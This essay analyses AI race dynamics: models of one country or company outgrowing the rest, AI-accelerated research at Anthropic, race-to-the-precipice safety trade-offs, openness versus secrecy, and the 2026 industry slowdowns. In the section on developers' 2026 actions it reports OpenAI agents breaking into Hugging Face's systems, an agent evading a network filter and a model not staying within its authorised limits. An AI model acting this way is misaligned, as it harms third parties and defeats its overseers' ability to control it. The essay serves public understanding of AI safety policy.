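A leader might become dominant without attacking anyone. In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson considered whether the leading country in AI could do so through economic growth alone.

If all countries grow at the same steady percentage rate, their shares of world output don't change. But AI and robots could build more AI and robots, so a larger economy might grow faster. Davidson illustrated this with the equation

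*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is an economy's starting output, *t* is time and *k* sets the speed of growth. The table applies it to two economies that start with 60 and 40 units of output, with *k* set at 1/6,000.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 50 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 90 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 99 | 6,000 | 118 | 98% |

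A different value of *k* would change the dates, but the larger economy would still increase its lead. A country or trading bloc could do this only if it had more than half of world output, because otherwise everyone else could trade together and form the larger economy. The United States has about a quarter, though Davidson thought it might reach about 70% if AI increased its share as much as the Industrial Revolution increased Britain's. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

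Davidson thought that copying was one of the strongest objections to the idea that a leader could outrun its rivals. Followers can adopt technologies without paying to discover them, as Japan and China did during the twentieth century. American companies would want to sell their AI abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might help a German factory build better robots, for example, and those robots would be in Germany. To stop this, the US government would have to block many profitable sales and prevent spying.

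He concluded, with a lot of uncertainty, that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thought the most likely case was an American-led bloc that extended its existing restrictions on chip exports.

A single company might be better at keeping its technology to itself, because it can coordinate its decisions more easily than a country can. But to outgrow the rest of the world, it would need physical equipment as well as AI. Davidson imagined a company that acquires $1 trillion of equipment and has nine months before a rival matches its AI. If the equipment could copy itself every month, the company would have $512 trillion of it after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion held by the rest of the world. If doubling took a year, as Davidson estimated for the period just after AI reaches human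 level, the company would have only $1.7 trillion. He thought a single company was unlikely to outgrow the world this way, but later considered it more likely because AI might advance well beyond human level before the expansion began.

### How far automation had got by late 2026

Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* says that a model leads a task if it can do most of the work from a general instruction while a person supervises. AI at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time.

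These percentages don't show how much faster the research went. If the 26% had taken no time and everything else had stayed the same, the work would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. A larger speedup would have to come partly from AI helping people with the rest.

Anthropic said in September that it had found no sustained doubling of its pace. In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published an estimate based on Anthropic's internal data and interviews with its staff. METR concluded that by October 2026 the company was progressing about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The lower part of that range is compatible with Anthropic's statement.

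METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but was very uncertain about that figure. It also warned that its index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and that progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. In informal polls, some employees guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, far more than the measured change in the company's progress.

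Outsiders can't fully check METR's estimate, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that explaining exactly what caused the speed-up could give others a roadmap for going faster, and that the information was commercially sensitive. A company that wants to stop rivals from copying its methods therefore has a reason to withhold evidence of how fast it is moving.

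If Anthropic has doubled its pace, a follower four months behind would trail by as much progress as Anthropic used to make in eight months. But METR studied only one company, and others may have sped up too. Anthropic also sells Claude, so companies with access to it can use a similar research assistant, though not Anthropic's unreleased models or internal tools.

### Whether the acceleration can feed itself

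A doubled pace might be a one-time increase or the start of continuous acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues studied when progress would keep accelerating without growth in staff or compute. Better algorithms produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better algorithms. The process sustains itself only if each round of improvement leads to another at least as large.

They combined three estimates:

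1. Research effort and the efficiency of algorithms have both been growing about threefold a year. This suggests that efficiency rises roughly in proportion to effort.
2. Tripling efficiency raises a model's score on Epoch's index by about 7 points.
3. For the process to sustain itself, those 7 points must make research about three times as productive. Each point must therefore add about 15%.

The best available evidence for the last link suggests that AI adds less than this. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that a recent Claude model made them four times as productive. Even if the whole fourfold gain came from those 16 points, each point would have raised productivity by only about 9%. Tripling efficiency would then make research only about 1.9 times as productive, so the acceleration would fade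 with each round.

Cunningham and colleagues call this calculation very rough. They think the engineers probably overestimated their gains, which would make the process weaker still. But AI's effect on research seems to be growing, so a past average may understate its current effect. In a note for METR (2026), two of the co-authors wrote that they couldn't rule out a rapid and extended acceleration.

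Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose two steps each account for half the compute a model needs, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the compute used in that step, the model would still need half as much as before. The leader would pull ahead for a while, then slow down until AI could improve the other step. A follower that copied the first improvement during the slowdown could catch up.

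Progress could also speed up in only some areas. AI may improve fastest at programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, and more slowly at work that is hard to judge. A developer could then be far ahead in writing software but lack the broad abilities needed to dominate its rivals. In November 2026, Epoch AI (2026) tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

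Forecasts differ widely. In a 2025 survey cited by Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute, which combines better algorithms with more chips, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median among people with strong forecasting records was 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. Clark was forecasting a different development, and such a system might still need more chips than a follower could get.

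## What copying does to developers' safety decisions

A leading developer can use its lead to work on safety, for example by testing a model for longer before releasing it. If rivals are only a few months behind, it has only that long for this work, and faster copying leaves it less time. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple model of this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013).

Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, regardless of the losers' precautions.

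A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its "enmity" towards the rival. The team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. The following steps show how much safety the leader can afford:

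1. If the leader chooses a safety level of *s*, the follower can win only by choosing a level below *s* − Δ.
2. If the follower lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
3. If the follower cuts its own safety just enough to win, it expects slightly less than *s* − Δ.
4. The follower has no reason to cut safety as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − Δ, or in other words as long as *s* is no more than Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses Δ/*e*, or complete safety if Δ/*e* is more than 1.

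With a lead of 0.4 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. If it chose 0.9, the follower could win with a level just under 0.5, which is better for the follower than the 0.45 it expects from the leader's victory.

Now suppose the follower copies some of the leader's technology and cuts the lead from 0.4 to 0.2. The table shows the chance of disaster before and after.

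| Enmity | Lead of 0.4 | Lead of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 47% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 60% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 0% | 0% |

The leader still wins in every case, but usually has to take more risk. Copying is harmless only when the remaining lead is large compared with the enmity.

### Knowing how close the rivals are

Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the risk depends on what the teams know. They assumed that each team's capability is a random number between 0 and *µ*, so a higher *µ* makes skill more important relative to taking risks. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

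| *µ* | Enmity | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In the model, the risk is always lowest when teams don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own. A team in that position can't tell whether cutting safety would change who wins, but it knows that a cut would make its own victory more dangerous. By contrast, a leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut safety to stay ahead. If teams know only their own capabilities, the weak ones take the most risk. The overall risk can then be higher than under full information when enmity is low and skill matters little, as in the second row.

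AI developers are closer to full information about each other's capabilities than to none, because benchmarks show how a rival's model compares soon after its release. They know less about models their rivals have not released.

More competitors make the race more dangerous when all teams know each other's capabilities. With *µ* and enmity both at 1, the chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five. A leader that publishes its methods or weights may therefore increase the risk both by shortening its lead and by letting more teams join.

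### When copying might make developers more careful

In the model, each team has to do its own safety work, and copying only reduces the leader's advantage in capability. But followers can copy safety methods too. This is part of the strategy that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls a "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that other companies can adopt Anthropic's safety methods once it publishes them, and that competition for staff pushes rivals to match its practices. Amodei asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few candidates do this.

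Amodei admits the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He considers even Anthropic's precautions badly inadequate, so he doesn't think the better practices justify the faster race.

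Being copied also makes a lead less valuable. If rivals will soon match a new model, its developer gains less by rushing it out, and rivals lose less by coming second. In the race model, copying then reduces enmity as well as the lead. Suppose it halves the lead from 0.4 to 0.2 and enmity from 1 to 0.5. The leader's safety level, Δ/*e*, stays at 0.4, and the chance of disaster stays at 60%. If enmity falls by a larger proportion than the lead, copying makes the race safer.

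This argument works for ordinary products, whose developers can share a market. It fails if the first developer to reach some level of capability gains a decisive strategic advantage, because nobody would then have time to copy it. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the first AI will be extremely powerful, so their model fits that case better. In the model by Aghion and colleagues, firms do the most research when they are level with their rivals, so even a company making ordinary products may rush to get ahead of rivals it expects to catch up again.

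*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people in a simulated race chose between safe and unsafe development. As the title indicates, falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. If real developers behave the same way, a follower that can catch up by copying may be less tempted to develop unsafely. But managers of a real company have more to lose and more to gain than participants in an experiment.

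### Who pays the alignment tax

Part of the alignment tax may be lost time, and copying limits how far behind a careful developer can fall. Suppose safety work slows the developer to 90% of its rival's pace. Without copying, it falls another 1.2 months behind every year. If it can reproduce each of the rival's advances after four months, and needs one more month to make the result safe, it never falls more than five months behind.

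Copying helps less if safety makes the finished AI less capable, because every model the developer copies also loses capability when it is made safe. If compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in the earlier calculation of lags, the leader's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. At that rate, a developer whose safe model needs twice as much compute as an unsafe one of the same ability is about three months behind a rival with equal resources. If the safe model needs ten times as much, the lag is about ten months.

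So an aligned developer keeps pace only if the tax is small or its rivals bear it too. Companies might agree to bear it, or a law might make them, but an unaligned AI that has escaped its developers' control won't bear it, which is a problem for the strategy-stealing assumption.

Customers can also give companies a financial reason to be careful. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models a race in which two teams choose each round whether to take precautions. They share each round's income in proportion to their speed, but a careless team that gets found out earns nothing, because customers refuse its product. Suppose carelessness makes a team 1.5 times as fast as a careful rival, which raises its share from half to 60%. If the chance of getting found out is more than one in six, being careful would earn the team more that round, on average. This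 calculation leaves out the cost of the precautions and the prize for finishing first, both of which favour carelessness.

### Openness and secrecy

If copying shortens a leader's lead, the leader might protect safety by keeping its work secret. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Nick Bostrom considered whether AI developers should publish their code, methods and plans. He thought openness would probably be good in the short run because more people could use the technology, but his main concern was the last stage of a race to build superintelligent AI.

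When every developer has the same algorithms, only compute and data separate them, so more of them are close to the frontier. Bostrom argued that the leader then couldn't pause for long without losing its place, even if it needed six months to build and test a safety method on the finished system. It also couldn't accept a large loss of performance. He gave the example of a safe AI that runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. If that means the safe AI needs a hundred times the compute, the growth rates above put its developer about 20 months behind. A developer with a long enough lead could use such an AI temporarily while it looked for a better method.

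A larger group of competitors is also more likely to include one that goes ahead without adequate precautions, even if none has bad intentions. Suppose ten developers could each build the same dangerous system, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one builds it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this problem, in which the least cautious actor decides the outcome, a form of the "unilateralist's curse". It cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

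Bostrom also saw advantages in openness:

- Outsiders can look for dangers that a developer has missed. He thought a developer can deceive itself more easily about safety than about capability, which it can test more objectively.
- A small group is less likely to keep all the benefits of AI for itself.
- Developers that expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety, and may find it easier to cooperate.

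The last advantage depends on developers keeping a promise to share their work. A company could publish while the stakes are low and stop when its lead becomes valuable. Bostrom thought this might avoid the worst effects of openness, but rivals would then have little reason to trust the company to share later.

He doubted that having many similar AIs would itself make the world safer. Developers that use the same code may reproduce the same flaw in all their systems, so the others might not restrain one that escaped control. Distillation could have a similar effect when the models share a base, since subliminal learning can pass on a trait that nobody notices in the data.

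Bostrom concluded that how open developers should be depends on the kind of information. He thought sharing safety techniques was clearly good, provided it didn't reveal too much else, and he generally favoured openness about a project's goals and governance. He was much more cautious about sharing code and scientific methods when advanced AI is close.

Secrecy may also delay rivals less than Bostrom hoped. Although OpenAI kept the method behind o1 secret, DeepSeek followed in 130 days, less than the six months in his example. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that secrecy also makes public debate about the dangers harder.

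### What developers did in 2026

In February, Anthropic explicitly tied its commitment to pause development to its lead over competitors. According to Semafor, it dropped its promise to pause whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and its new policy no longer commits it to pause if it lacks a significant lead. This resembles the race model, in which a leader has less room for safety when a rival is close.

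OpenAI slowed down after incidents involving its own agents. In July, a group of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some of its training for two weeks. In September, after another agent evaded a network filter, OpenAI announced a wider pause in training and using its most capable models with tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters then relayed a report that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

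On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for AI companies to slow the pace at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that the Hugging Face attack might have been catastrophic if the agents had been more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
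2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours that Saturday. *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026) cites an OpenAI executive who said the three companies had already been working together on safety for several weeks.

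Three days after Amodei's essay, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat. He pointed out that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. He argued that a company can be careful without any agreement. That is easier if the delay does the company little harm.

The second step of Amodei's plan faces a legal obstacle, because competitors that agree to limit their progress may break antitrust law. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that he wants governments to grant limited exemptions for cooperation on safety.

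On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called this a very substantial delay because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A typical leading model stays ahead for about seven weeks, so a six-week delay could use up most of that lead.

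Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), he thinks only a law can ensure widespread compliance. A law would impose the same delay on his American rivals, but not on developers in countries that don't adopt it. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that such rules would let established companies keep newcomers out, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

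### Whether rivals copied restraint or speed

OpenAI copied Anthropic's promise about evaluators within hours. UA.News reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also responded to the November essay within a few hours, publishing a statement that proposed flexible limits on how much more intelligent than humans a superintelligence could become. But a company can endorse a limit on future systems without delaying anything it is building now.

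The table compares the main signs of restraint with signs that companies kept up their pace.

| Company | Restraint | Continued speed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Delayed pre-training by at least six weeks | Released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November |
| OpenAI | Paused training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Epoch AI tested in November |
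| Google | Joined the safety cooperation with OpenAI and Anthropic | Released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November |
| Meta | Delayed its Muse model | Doubted the need for an industry-wide slowdown |

The count of Google's releases comes from Freedom Bunker, a partisan site. New products are also weak evidence of how fast a company is currently moving, since it may have trained them months earlier. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have held back in some parts of their work while moving quickly in others. Amodei acknowledged that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continued during the delay, which will make up for some of the lost time.

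It is also hard to tell copying from responses to a common cause. OpenAI's first pause came before Amodei's September essay, and both of its pauses followed incidents with its own agents. The Hugging Face attack gave every other developer a reason for caution. The clearest case of one company copying another's restraint is OpenAI's promise about evaluators, because OpenAI adopted the measure immediately after Anthropic announced it.

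A promise is much easier to copy than a delay, and outsiders can't easily confirm either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for training or will see when training starts. Anthropic also decides for itself when its precautions are good enough to continue. The post notes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October for its stock-market listing. Its author believes that Anthropic did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. That risk makes the prospectus better evidence than the essay, although the prospectus doesn't show how much the delay slowed Anthropic down.

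Changes that require a company to reassign staff or forgo sales are more informative than endorsements. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Anthropic said it had moved more than 100 employees from developing capabilities to alignment and safety. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June, probably giving up much of a several-month lead. Both accounts come from the company, but former employees and customers could contradict them.

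Independent checks may soon provide better evidence. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed on 3 December to hire external auditors by the end of the month to monitor model safety, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. Auditors could find out whether a company actually delayed its training only if the company gave them access to its schedules and computing records.

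Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving their evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly because the companies have intellectual property to protect. Anthropic removed evidence from METR's study of Anthropic's research speed for a similar reason. Fear of being copied can therefore prevent outsiders from confirming that a company has slowed down, which gives its rivals less reason to slow down too.
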